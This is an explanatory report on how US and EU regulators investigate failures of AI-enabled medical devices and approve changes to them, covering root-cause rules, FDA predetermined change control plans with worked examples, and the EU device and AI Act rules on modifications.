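# How medical device regulators handle learning systems whose failures cannot be traced

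## How regulators investigate a failed device, and what a learning system changes

A medical device is a product, other than a drug, that its maker sells for diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients. Hospital beds, insulin pumps and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays are all devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the United States. In the European Union, national authorities enforce the main law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, known as the EU Medical Device Regulation.

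In an AI device, a model trained on data performs at least one function. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software line by line. A trained model gets its behaviour from numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. When the model later gives a wrong output, its maker can often read every one of those numbers and still not know why they produced it. Device law grew up around more legible failures. It expects a maker to find out why a device failed, remove the cause and show that the remedy works. (Under Executive Order 14434, the FDA (2026) has since 16 November 2026 written "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" in new documents, with the same meaning.)

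### How a device reaches the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and offers three main routes to sale. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, meaning that the intended use is the same and any difference in technology raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 878 AI devices that had come through this route by March 2024.

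A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no older product to match, so its maker files a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later makers can cite that first product in their own 510(k) applications. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

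In the European Union, the maker of a device declares that the device conforms to the law and puts the CE mark on it, without approval from a central agency. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country designates to assess devices before sale. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the technical file.

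All of these routes assess a product as it stands on one date. A maker that later wants to change the model may need a new review. In the United States, it can avoid this by having the change authorized in advance, along with the device.

Once the device is on sale, the maker must also keep a file of complaints. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defined a complaint broadly, as any communication alleging a deficiency in a device's quality, safety or performance after release. The maker must send the FDA a device report when it learns of a death, serious injury or malfunction linked to its product. It may also have to carry out a recall. Chen and colleagues cite the FDA's definition of a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law, so a recalled device does not always go back to the maker. The FDA's *Electric Bed Recall* (2026) describes Medline removing some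 of its beds from use and correcting others where they stand. For software, the correction is often an update. Firms start nearly all recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one if a firm refuses.

### From complaint to corrective action

Investigators use root-cause analysis to find the cause whose removal would prevent a failure from recurring. It depends on a distinction between a correction, which repairs the affected product, and a corrective action, which removes the cause. Tartal, in *Corrective and Preventive Actions*, an FDA training talk on the rules in force before 2026, gives the example of a misspelled word on a slide. Fixing the word is a correction, while finding out why misspellings reach the slides and adding a spell-check to the speaker's preparation is a corrective action.

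For almost thirty years, US regulations that took effect on 1 June 1997 required every device maker to have procedures for "investigating the cause of nonconformities relating to product, processes, and the quality system" (21 CFR 820.100(a)(2)). A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a specified requirement. The next two items required the maker to identify the action that would prevent recurrence, then verify or validate that the action was effective and did not harm the finished device. If a maker broke these rules, its device was legally "adulterated", and regulators could act against both the product and the people responsible.

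The Quality Management System Regulation replaced that wording on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), the new regulation incorporates by reference ISO 13485:2016, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. Clause 8.5.2 of the standard, as given in the online copy *ISO 13485:2016 REFERENCE*, now requires the maker to "take action to eliminate the cause of nonconformities in order to prevent recurrence", without undue delay and in proportion to their effects. The maker's written procedure must cover "determining the causes of nonconformities", checking that the action does no harm, and reviewing whether it worked.

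Read strictly, the word "determining" requires more than "investigating" a cause, but the FDA does not appear to have intended a stricter requirement. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (FDA, 2024) calls the standard's requirements, taken as a whole, "substantially similar" to the old ones. Many other regulators use the same standard, so a manufacturer selling in both the US and Europe follows much the same clause, although EU law adds its own investigation duties after a serious incident.

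In practice, an investigation starts with a complaint. Under the old rule, the maker had to evaluate every complaint and investigate any that pointed to a possible failure to meet specifications, unless it had already investigated a similar one. For an event serious enough to report to the FDA, the investigator had to determine whether the device met its specifications, whether it was being used for treatment or diagnosis at the time, and how it related to the harm. If the maker chose not to investigate a complaint, it had to record the reason and who made the decision. The current rule, reproduced in the eCFR's *Control of records*, still requires records of the review, evaluation and investigation of complaints.

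Next the investigator tries to reproduce the failure, with the returned device or under the same conditions. Section 820.100 did not list reproduction as a separate duty, but an engineer who can reproduce a failure at will can test competing explanations for it.

Investigators then look for the cause. The fullest official account of this step is the Global Harmonization Task Force's *Guidance on corrective action and preventive action and related QMS processes* (2010), a non-binding text by a group of regulators and device companies. Under this guidance, investigators should collect evidence, interview the people involved, inspect the site of the event and look for similar earlier failures. The Task Force lists tools such as the "5 Whys", in which the investigator keeps asking why until the answer is something worth changing, and "Is/Is Not", which compares the situations where the problem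 occurs with those where it does not. Investigators should not mistake a symptom for a cause or stop at the first cause they find, since most events have several. They must also describe how the cause led to the bad outcome.

The maker then takes corrective action and checks that it worked. Before putting a change into effect, the maker should ask whether it removes the cause, whether it covers every affected product and whether it creates new risks. In Tartal's spell-check example, the remedy damages the presentation if it starts replacing correct words. After the change, the maker gathers data over a period of time and returns to the investigation if the failure persists. The depth of this work depends on risk. A trivial, isolated fault may need only a correction, while a dangerous one may call for a redesign.

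### When the maker finds no cause

Neither version of the American rule specifies what a maker must do if an honest investigation finds no cause. The old version required procedures for investigating, and a maker could comply without finding the cause. The Task Force describes the purpose of an investigation as finding the root cause "whenever possible", and it wants the maker to set an end point beforehand, because an overlong inquiry delays the repair. Its rule of thumb is that the investigator has probably found the causes that matter if removing them would correct 80% of the effects. For complaints under the new regulation, the law firm AGG's *Harmony and Me* reports that the FDA expects a "reasonable and good faith effort" to obtain the information an investigation needs. The FDA's recall records include a category for causes that the recalling firm could not determine.

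A maker must deal with an unsafe device even if the cause of the problem is unknown. The Task Force allows a maker to take no further action beyond continued monitoring only if no safety issue exists and the device meets its regulatory requirements. If the danger is immediate, the maker may have to stop shipments or warn users before anyone knows the cause. Similarly, under Health Canada's *Guidance on Investigation of Reported Medical Device Problems (GUI-0065)* (2011), the process is complete when the company has effectively controlled the risks it identified.

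A maker that cannot find the cause of a failure cannot take a corrective action, which by definition removes a cause. It can still replace units, narrow the approved use, add a warning or withdraw the product, and any of these may protect patients well enough. But it has no reason to expect that the failure will not return in some other form.

According to Chen and colleagues, the analysis also comes mainly from the manufacturer, through its quality system, and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense and addresses the danger to the public. Under the agency's procedures, staff should consider an inspection to establish the root cause in the most serious recalls.

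### Locked and adaptive models

How much a trained model disrupts this routine depends on whether it changes after release. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Solaiman (2025) notes in *From Bench to Bedside* that device regulation has typically covered locked models. An adaptive model changes its behaviour in use, so its outputs may differ from those the regulator saw at approval.

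Some adaptive software adjusts only to the individual patient. The dosing software of the iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the patient's body weight and then keeps adjusting to that person. A continuously learning model updates itself for all its users, based on data collected in use. No device with such a model appears to have FDA authorization, but this is hard for outsiders to confirm because the agency identifies AI devices by hand from their authorization summaries and, as Chen and colleagues observe, does not give them a separate code.

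A locked model makes it easier to reproduce the failure. A hose that cracked in a hospital may never crack on the test bench, but a locked model repeats its mistake every time the investigator supplies the same input, provided someone kept that input and the version of the software. Because an adaptive model changes in use, the investigator also needs a copy of the model from the day of the failure.

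Deciding whether anything failed is harder. Suppose a cancer-detection model is specified to find 90% of tumours. It can miss one tumour, or ten in a hundred, without breaching that requirement. The old complaint rule would still have required an investigation if a miss led to a reportable injury, but the investigator could truthfully record that the device met its specifications. Factories have long had the same difficulty. Tartal describes a production process that normally rejects 5% of parts, where nobody investigates each rejected part. If the rate climbs to 10%, something has changed and the maker should find out what. A model's maker can likewise investigate when the model's error rate changes, but only if someone measures that rate after sale.

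The remedy is the other weak point. Fitting a better hose to a ventilator leaves the rest of the machine unchanged, but retraining a model changes a great many weights at once, so a new version that finds the missed tumour may miss others that the old version caught. The maker has to test the whole range of cases again to show that the fix does no harm. Tartal also recalls that, as an auditor, he began to doubt how much a company had investigated when it repeatedly gave staff training as its corrective action. A maker that retrains its model after every complaint gives auditors reason for the same doubt.

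Performance can also change when nobody has modified the device, which is called drift. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat older patients, a locked model becomes less accurate on images unlike those in its training data. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the new regulation requires fresh verification after release when the design changes. Lenz is writing about generative AI, where changes may be continuous, but drift in a locked model does not trigger this verification because the design stays the same.

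Device law has a precedent for results that nobody can fully inspect. The Code of Federal Regulations required makers to validate a process "with a high degree of assurance" when later inspection and testing could not fully verify its results, and to revalidate it where appropriate after a change. Sterilization is the usual example, since opening an implant's package to test it spoils the implant. Regulators have therefore accepted evidence that a process works reliably in place of inspecting each product. Such evidence supports the decision to sell a product, but it is much less help in explaining why one particular item failed.

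### What it means to trace a failure

Suppose a ventilator hose cracks and a patient loses air. An investigator may use the lot number to trace the failure to a manufacturing step, finding that the supplier cured the rubber too briefly that week. Tests may also identify the conditions under which the hoses fail, by showing that they crack only in hospitals that use a certain disinfectant. A materials scientist may then explain how the disinfectant attacks under-cured rubber until it splits. With a hose, investigators can pursue all three inquiries, and each helps the others.

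Suppose a model misses a tumour on a mammogram. The development records may show that the training data held almost no images from one brand of scanner, or that an installation error cropped the picture before the model received it. Either finding traces the failure to a step in design or manufacture. Testing may also show that the model misses small tumours in dense breast tissue far more often than other tumours, which traces the failure to a type of input. The maker can respond by adding images, repairing the installation or warning radiologists, and then measure whether the misses become rarer.

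Investigators usually cannot get a mechanistic explanation, an account of the internal computation that turned a particular image into a particular score. Solaiman observes that even computer scientists can struggle to understand why a model made a particular recommendation. Some models can generate reasons for their answers, but this does not solve the problem, because Solaiman warns that the supporting evidence may be fabricated.

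When a learning system's failure "cannot be traced", the missing part is mainly this internal account. Neither section 820.100 nor clause 8.5.2 explicitly requires one. Both refer to causes, and the Task Force asks for a description of the link between cause and outcome. These texts leave open whether a well-tested pattern, such as many more misses in dense tissue, is enough of a link.

Missing records can also block the other two inquiries. A hospital may not have kept the image, or may not know which version of the software read it. The old American rule required makers to keep a master record of each device's specifications, including its software, and to retain their records for the device's expected life and at least two years. It did not list training data among the required records. FDA inspectors could read and copy those files, but patients and outside researchers have no such right,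 and Solaiman notes that makers can invoke intellectual property law to keep their algorithms from inspection. A device maker that builds on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model from another company, may never have had the training records.

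## Predetermined change control plans in the United States

US law normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily meet that test. A maker can seek authorization for such changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device application. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and describes how it will test each one. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can later release those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

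The FDA's main aim was to let manufacturers improve their models faster. A manufacturer that follows a change control plan also builds a record of each version and the tests it passed, and an investigator can use that record after a failure.

### How the plan became law

The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, traces predetermined change control plans to a mismatch between the FDA's one-time review and AI devices, which makers expect to keep changing. In April 2019 the agency published a discussion paper proposing to let makers submit planned changes in advance, and asked the public 18 questions about the idea. It reaffirmed the approach in an action plan in January 2021.

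Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a maker does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The changed device must keep its intended use and remain safe and effective. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025), the FDA official Jessica Paulsen pointed out that the section covers every type of device, with or without AI.

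It is hard to say when the FDA authorized the first plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. The earliest plan in its sample dates from the third quarter of 2023, but the sample leaves out any plan older than the statute.

The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024). The law firm King & Spalding judged the two versions largely consistent in *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The final version covers AI in general, while the draft covered only machine learning. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA also added a section on version control.

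In August 2025 the FDA issued the version now in force, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). The agency's web page for it lists no changes from the December 2024 text and describes the contents of a plan in almost the same words. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary by two lawyers, describes the same topics, including labelling, quality-system duties and the changes that still need an application. The policy therefore appears to be much the same.

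No manufacturer needs a plan, and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorized it. According to the FDA, departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could then seek a seizure or an injunction.

### What a plan contains

The FDA recommends that a predetermined change control plan have three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should reach afterwards. The list should be short, and the manufacturer must be able to test every item on it. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on new data, supporting another brand of scanner, and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA has already authorized the device.

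The second part, the modification protocol, describes the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change. The third, the impact assessment, covers benefits and risks. In it, the maker compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, considers how one change might affect another, and describes the combined effect of all the changes.

Most of the detail is in the protocol, which has four components, starting with data management. The maker explains where new data will come from and how it will decide the right answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For a tumour detector, this might be a biopsy result or the agreed reading of several radiologists. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the developers should have no access to them. If a maker plans to reuse test data, the FDA asks how the maker will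 limit what its developers learn about them.

The maker next describes its retraining practices, identifying which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or evidence of drift. It should separately justify any planned changes to the model's structure, such as adding layers to a neural network.

The maker sets the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for the performance evaluation in advance. Two common measurements are sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the model correctly clears. Improving one can reduce the other, so the FDA asks how the maker will check for an unacceptable drop in either. The maker should test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version.

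The update procedures cover how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, how the labelling changes and how the maker watches for problems after release. If a device must carry a unique device identifier (a code on its label), a new version needs a new identifier.

The FDA suggests a table with one row for each planned change and one column for each component of the protocol. A reviewer can then see which data, training method, test and release procedure apply to each change.

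### Who makes the update, and where it applies

The maker must also state whether each update is manual or automatic. A manual update requires a person to review the change or take some other step before it takes effect, while an automatic update is made by the software itself, which makes the model adaptive. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates but treats them as more complex, and it suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the model.

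A global update gives every copy of the device the same new model. A local update changes the model only for a particular hospital or patient, and the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify it. Either kind can be manual or automatic. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a certain disorder, then updates it only at the relevant hospitals.

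### Changes that still need an application

A manufacturer can use the plan only for changes that are listed in it and made by the listed methods. The examples in the FDA's appendix show which changes qualify.

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms with similar sensitivity | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
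| Skin lesion software | Use with two more smartphones that meet the camera specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checker | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting air around a collapsed lung on the same X-rays |

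In the strictest case, the ventilator maker had planned the change and obtained permission for it, but the permission no longer applied because the maker could not use the reference standard named in its protocol. A change to the plan itself will generally need an application too.

### A retrained alarm, from plan to release

In the FDA's intensive care example, the software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Sensitivity may fall slightly compared with the original device, but by no more than a fixed amount called the non-inferiority margin. The FDA writes the baseline sensitivity as *y*% and the margin as *z*%, without giving actual figures.

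Suppose that *y* is 90 and *z* is 3 percentage points. The maker collects recordings as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model, and runs the original and new versions on test patients whom the developers have never seen. Because the number of patients is limited, the measured difference in sensitivity comes with a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data. The whole interval must lie above −3 points. If the new version detects 89.5% of episodes and the interval runs from −2.1 to +1.1 points, it meets this requirement. The maker must also show a statistically significant fall in false alarms.

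If the model meets both criteria, the maker updates the labelling with the new performance figures, informs users, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version without sending the FDA an application.

Now suppose that the new version detects 88.5% of episodes and the interval runs from −3.6 to +0.6. The measured loss is 1.5 points, but the maker cannot rule out a loss of more than 3, so the model fails even if it has halved the number of false alarms. Under the FDA's recommendations, the maker should have committed in its protocol to record such a failure and not release the change. It may repeat the test only if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for instance because a technician loaded the wrong patients' recordings.

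In this root-cause analysis, the maker only has to establish whether something outside the plan spoiled the test. It does not have to find out why the retrained model misses more episodes, because patients continue to use the old version instead of the failed one.

### Fibresolve, an authorized device with a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that IMVARIA made to its Fibresolve software under its predetermined change control plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Fibresolve reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related conditions. The FDA authorized Fibresolve in 2024 through the De Novo route, with a plan that specified the permitted types of change and the protocol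 for making them.

Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes in the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original device's thresholds of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The maker had also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points against version 1.

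Both versions analyzed scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Version 2 identified 37 of them and version 1 identified 34. Among the other 217 patients, version 2 raised 26 false alarms and version 1 raised 29. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. This result is well inside the margin, but it does not establish that version 2 is better.

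The two versions gave different answers for only ten of the 300 patients. The totals imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. Both versions detected just 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have followed IMVARIA's example. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorized plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices in their sample, or 5.4%.

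Other counts suggest a higher total. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* lists plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. The most recent count, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, runs to April 2026 but covers only radiology. It includes 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The counts conflict, because the 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for all specialties over three years.

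The researchers may have used different definitions, but the public records are also unreliable. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. Still, most AI devices have no plan in every count, and the radiology figures suggest that the number with plans rose quickly after the December 2024 guidance.

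Most of the planned changes in the radiology review involve retraining on more data, working with more equipment or optimizing the algorithm. Eglovitch reports that, among plans with a notification scheme, 70% would tell users about an update by changing the labelling or instructions, 33% through messages in the software and 30% by writing to users directly. A doctor who does not reread the instructions could therefore miss that the model has changed.

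Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. One plausible barrier is the work of designing and justifying tests for changes a maker may never make. A maker that expects to update its model only once may find an ordinary application easier.

### Tracing a failure to an update

Suppose a hospital reports that the intensive care software did not sound an alarm while a patient deteriorated. If the hospital kept the recording and knows which version was running, the maker can run that version and the previous one on the recording. If the earlier version sounds the alarm and the later one does not, the update introduced the error. The maker can then withdraw the update and restore the earlier version, which is known as a rollback. Even without a mechanistic explanation, the investigator has found a cause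 whose removal prevents this failure from recurring.

Several of the FDA's recommendations make such a comparison easier. The plan has its own version number, which the FDA cites in the letter authorizing the device. The maker documents every change, along with the analysis supporting it, in its quality system. In the appendix, the FDA asks makers to consider how users will see the version number when they review an output, how the maker will track harmful events for different updates, and whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for a rollback. The FDA does not require every device to have a rollback plan.

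The comparison is useful only when the versions give different results. If Fibresolve misses the disease in a patient with good lung function, version 1 would probably have missed it too. The maker would learn that the update did not cause the error, but would still have to look for the cause in the training data or the type of patient.

Even when a failure comes from an update, the maker may not know which part of the update caused it. Version 2 of Fibresolve introduced a new network and three new inputs at once. After retraining, the maker cannot simply look up which new training examples led to a particular mistake. If it rolls back the update without learning more about the cause, the same error may return in the next update. It can add the failed case to its tests, but a model may pass that test and still fail on similar cases.

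A rollback can also bring back old errors. If a doctor had relied on version 2 of Fibresolve for one of the two patients whom only version 1 got right, an investigator could correctly trace the mistake to the update. But withdrawing version 2 would restore version 1's errors on the other eight. The maker would have to decide which version does less harm overall, and could not do that from the cause of one failure.

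Local and automatic updates make the records much harder to keep. With global manual updates, a maker that releases one version a year has five versions to store after five years. If 200 hospitals each have a model that changes every week, the maker has more than 10,000 new versions to store each year. It can retest or restore only the versions it has saved.

A plan can also speed up repairs. If the maker finds that its model misses a certain kind of case, and the plan allows retraining on new data, the maker can collect more of those cases, retrain and test the model, and release it without waiting for the FDA. This works only for repairs the maker foresaw when it wrote the plan. If the model needs a kind of input the plan does not mention, the maker has to file an application, however urgent the problem.

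### Criticisms and replies

Surgeons are among the supporters of these plans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. Critics mostly accept the need for a mechanism like this, but object that people outside the manufacturer can check so little.

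*Evaluating Transparency* scores the public documents for radiology devices on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries detailed continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The paper recommends that the FDA require standardized reporting of these controls before authorizing a plan.

The FDA recommends that public documents summarize the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. It does not list monitoring thresholds, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets. FDA reviewers see the whole plan, so a plan may be more detailed than its public summary. Hospitals do not see the whole plan, and without the thresholds they cannot tell whether a drop in accuracy on their own patients should have led to an update.

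The FDA does not review the test results for each update before release. The maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file, where FDA inspectors can read it. If the maker later files an application for the device, it has to summarize its past updates, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether updates made under the plan were adequate. The agency in effect makes its judgement earlier, when it approves the methods and criteria, and relies on the maker to apply them honestly.

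Another objection is that a test can reveal only the failures that its data contain. The 300 patients in the Fibresolve comparison came from registries and trials that enrolled people between 2005 and 2018. Reusing their data made the comparison fair, since any difference between the results had to come from the software. But the data could not show how either version would perform on scanners introduced after 2018. The FDA addresses part of this problem by asking makers how they will keep their data relevant as equipment and patients change, and which difficult cases they will include. Patients depend on monitoring after release to catch failures that nobody thought to test for.

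Repeated use of the same test data creates a further risk. Suppose a maker trains 20 versions, all slightly too weak to deserve a pass, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The maker could then release that version in good faith. The FDA addresses this risk by asking about reused test data, but the protection depends on how strict an answer the agency accepts.

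The last criticism is that many small changes can add up to a large one. If each new version of the intensive care alarm could lose 3 points of sensitivity compared with the version before it, five updates could take it from 90% to 75% without failing a test. To prevent this, the FDA has the maker also compare each version with the original device, which limits the total loss to 3 points. The impact assessment must also cover the combined effect of all the changes. Section 515C requires a competitor that bases its 510(k) on a device with a plan to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. If the FDA later clears an updated version through a new 510(k), competitors can use that version instead.

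These safeguards work well for overall averages but less well for small groups of patients, where a serious drop in performance can have little effect on the average. Fibresolve's protocol required a check that version 2 was no worse than version 1 in subgroups, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their published subgroup comparisons as exploratory and do not use them to support claims about any particular group. With 83 cases of the disease divided by age, sex, scanner and lung function, the comparisons could have detected only large differences.

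## Approving changes to a learning device in the European Union

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, retraining a model changes a certified product, and the notified body may have to assess the new version before release. The maker cannot yet rely on a change plan like the American one. From August 2028 it may also have to comply with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act has its own test for changes, which exempts those the maker planned at the first assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the device rules as well, but this is not yet law.

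### When the notified body must assess a retrained model

The Medical Device Regulation has no special rule for retraining. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest, and the class affects how closely the notified body examines a change. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision based on that information could seriously harm a patient, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

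For a class III device, the notified body examines the product's own technical file. Annex IX of the Regulation then requires the maker to get approval for any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or its conditions of use. The notified body decides whether the change needs only a supplement to the existing certificate or a new conformity assessment, the full procedure for checking that a device meets the law.

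For most software in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the maker's quality system and reads the technical files of representative devices only. The maker must report any substantial change it plans to that system or to the range of devices it covers. For changes to the design of a single product, much depends on the maker's contract with the notified body, because Annex VII lets each notified body set its own reporting arrangements and its own checks on how significant a change is. Two makers with similar updates may therefore get different answers. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that "diverging practices across the EU" are a problem for certification in general.

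The most detailed official guidance on software changes covers only devices certified under the older directives. When the Regulation took effect in May 2021, these devices were allowed to stay on sale for a transitional period, which now ends in December 2027 or December 2028 depending on their class. They lose this right if the maker significantly changes their design or intended purpose. MDCG 2020-3, published by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators chaired by the Commission, explains which changes are significant. A changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature generally counts as significant, but a security update or the correction of an error that poses no safety risk does not.

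Retraining is closer to a changed algorithm, since it changes the model's weights. The guidance makes an exception for corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted. The maker of an older device may therefore be able to retrain its model to fix a dangerous fault, but may lose the right to sell the device if it retrains the model only to improve accuracy.

According to a 2024 questionnaire on AI devices from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, its members do not consider a device certifiable if its model keeps learning in the field. They make an exception if the manufacturer ensures that the device operates safely within the limits of the validation in its technical file. Dosing software might therefore be certifiable if it can adjust only within a tested range, but it would not be if its model could change in any direction.

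Drift in a locked model triggers none of these rules. The device still comes up for review eventually, because a certificate lasts at most five years, according to a UK government summary of the Commission's proposal. The proposal would generally remove that limit and rely on periodic reviews matched to the device's risk.

### What the AI Act counts as a substantial modification

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI device is high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing says the vast majority of AI devices meet this condition.

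A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

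Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the maker defined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. Unlike the FDA's guidance, it does not set out a test protocol with acceptance criteria.

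The AI Act's exemption for systems that continue to learn does not clearly cover a locked model that its maker retrains in-house, because a recital describes continuing to learn as adapting automatically. But such a model does not need the exemption if the maker planned the retraining in the initial assessment, because the change then falls outside the definition of a substantial modification.

The treatment of unplanned retraining is less clear, because the definition includes no test for when a change "affects" compliance. On a narrow reading, a new version that still meets every requirement leaves compliance unaffected. On a broad reading, almost any unplanned retraining would need a new assessment, because adding training images reopens the question of whether the training data meet the law. A cautious maker will therefore describe its likely retraining in the first file.

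*Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (MDCG, 2025) is the main official guidance on how the two laws fit together. The document, numbered MDCG 2025-6, is a set of questions and answers from June 2025. The MDCG and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a similar committee for the AI Act, endorsed it. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the laws.

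According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, an explanation of the guidance for device makers, a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically the same as a significant change under the device rules, so the maker has to apply both tests. A planned update may need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need the notified body's approval under the device rules. The maker does not have to go through two separate procedures, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. The guidance limits the AI Act exemption to changes that the original file clearly specified and the initial assessment covered. A general promise to improve the model with new data would probably not qualify.

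Neither law requires a mechanistic explanation before a retrained model can be approved. But the AI Act should give investigators better records. Makers will have to document the source and contents of their training data, which the old American quality rules did not explicitly require, and their systems will have to log events automatically.

### The law in force after the digital omnibus

AI devices were due to come under the high-risk duties on 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI, moved that date back by a year because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The new regulation is adopted law, so the August 2027 start date in MDCG 2025-6 is out of date. It sets these dates for AI devices:

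| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must have specified which AI Act duties may be limited because product laws already give equivalent protection |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties start to apply to AI devices |
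| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities, including those already on sale |

The omnibus left the definition of substantial modification and Article 43(4) unchanged. The Commission's new power to limit duties covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it cannot be used to alter the rule on planned changes. The Commission could use it to limit the duties on logging and training data, but only where product law already protects people at least as well.

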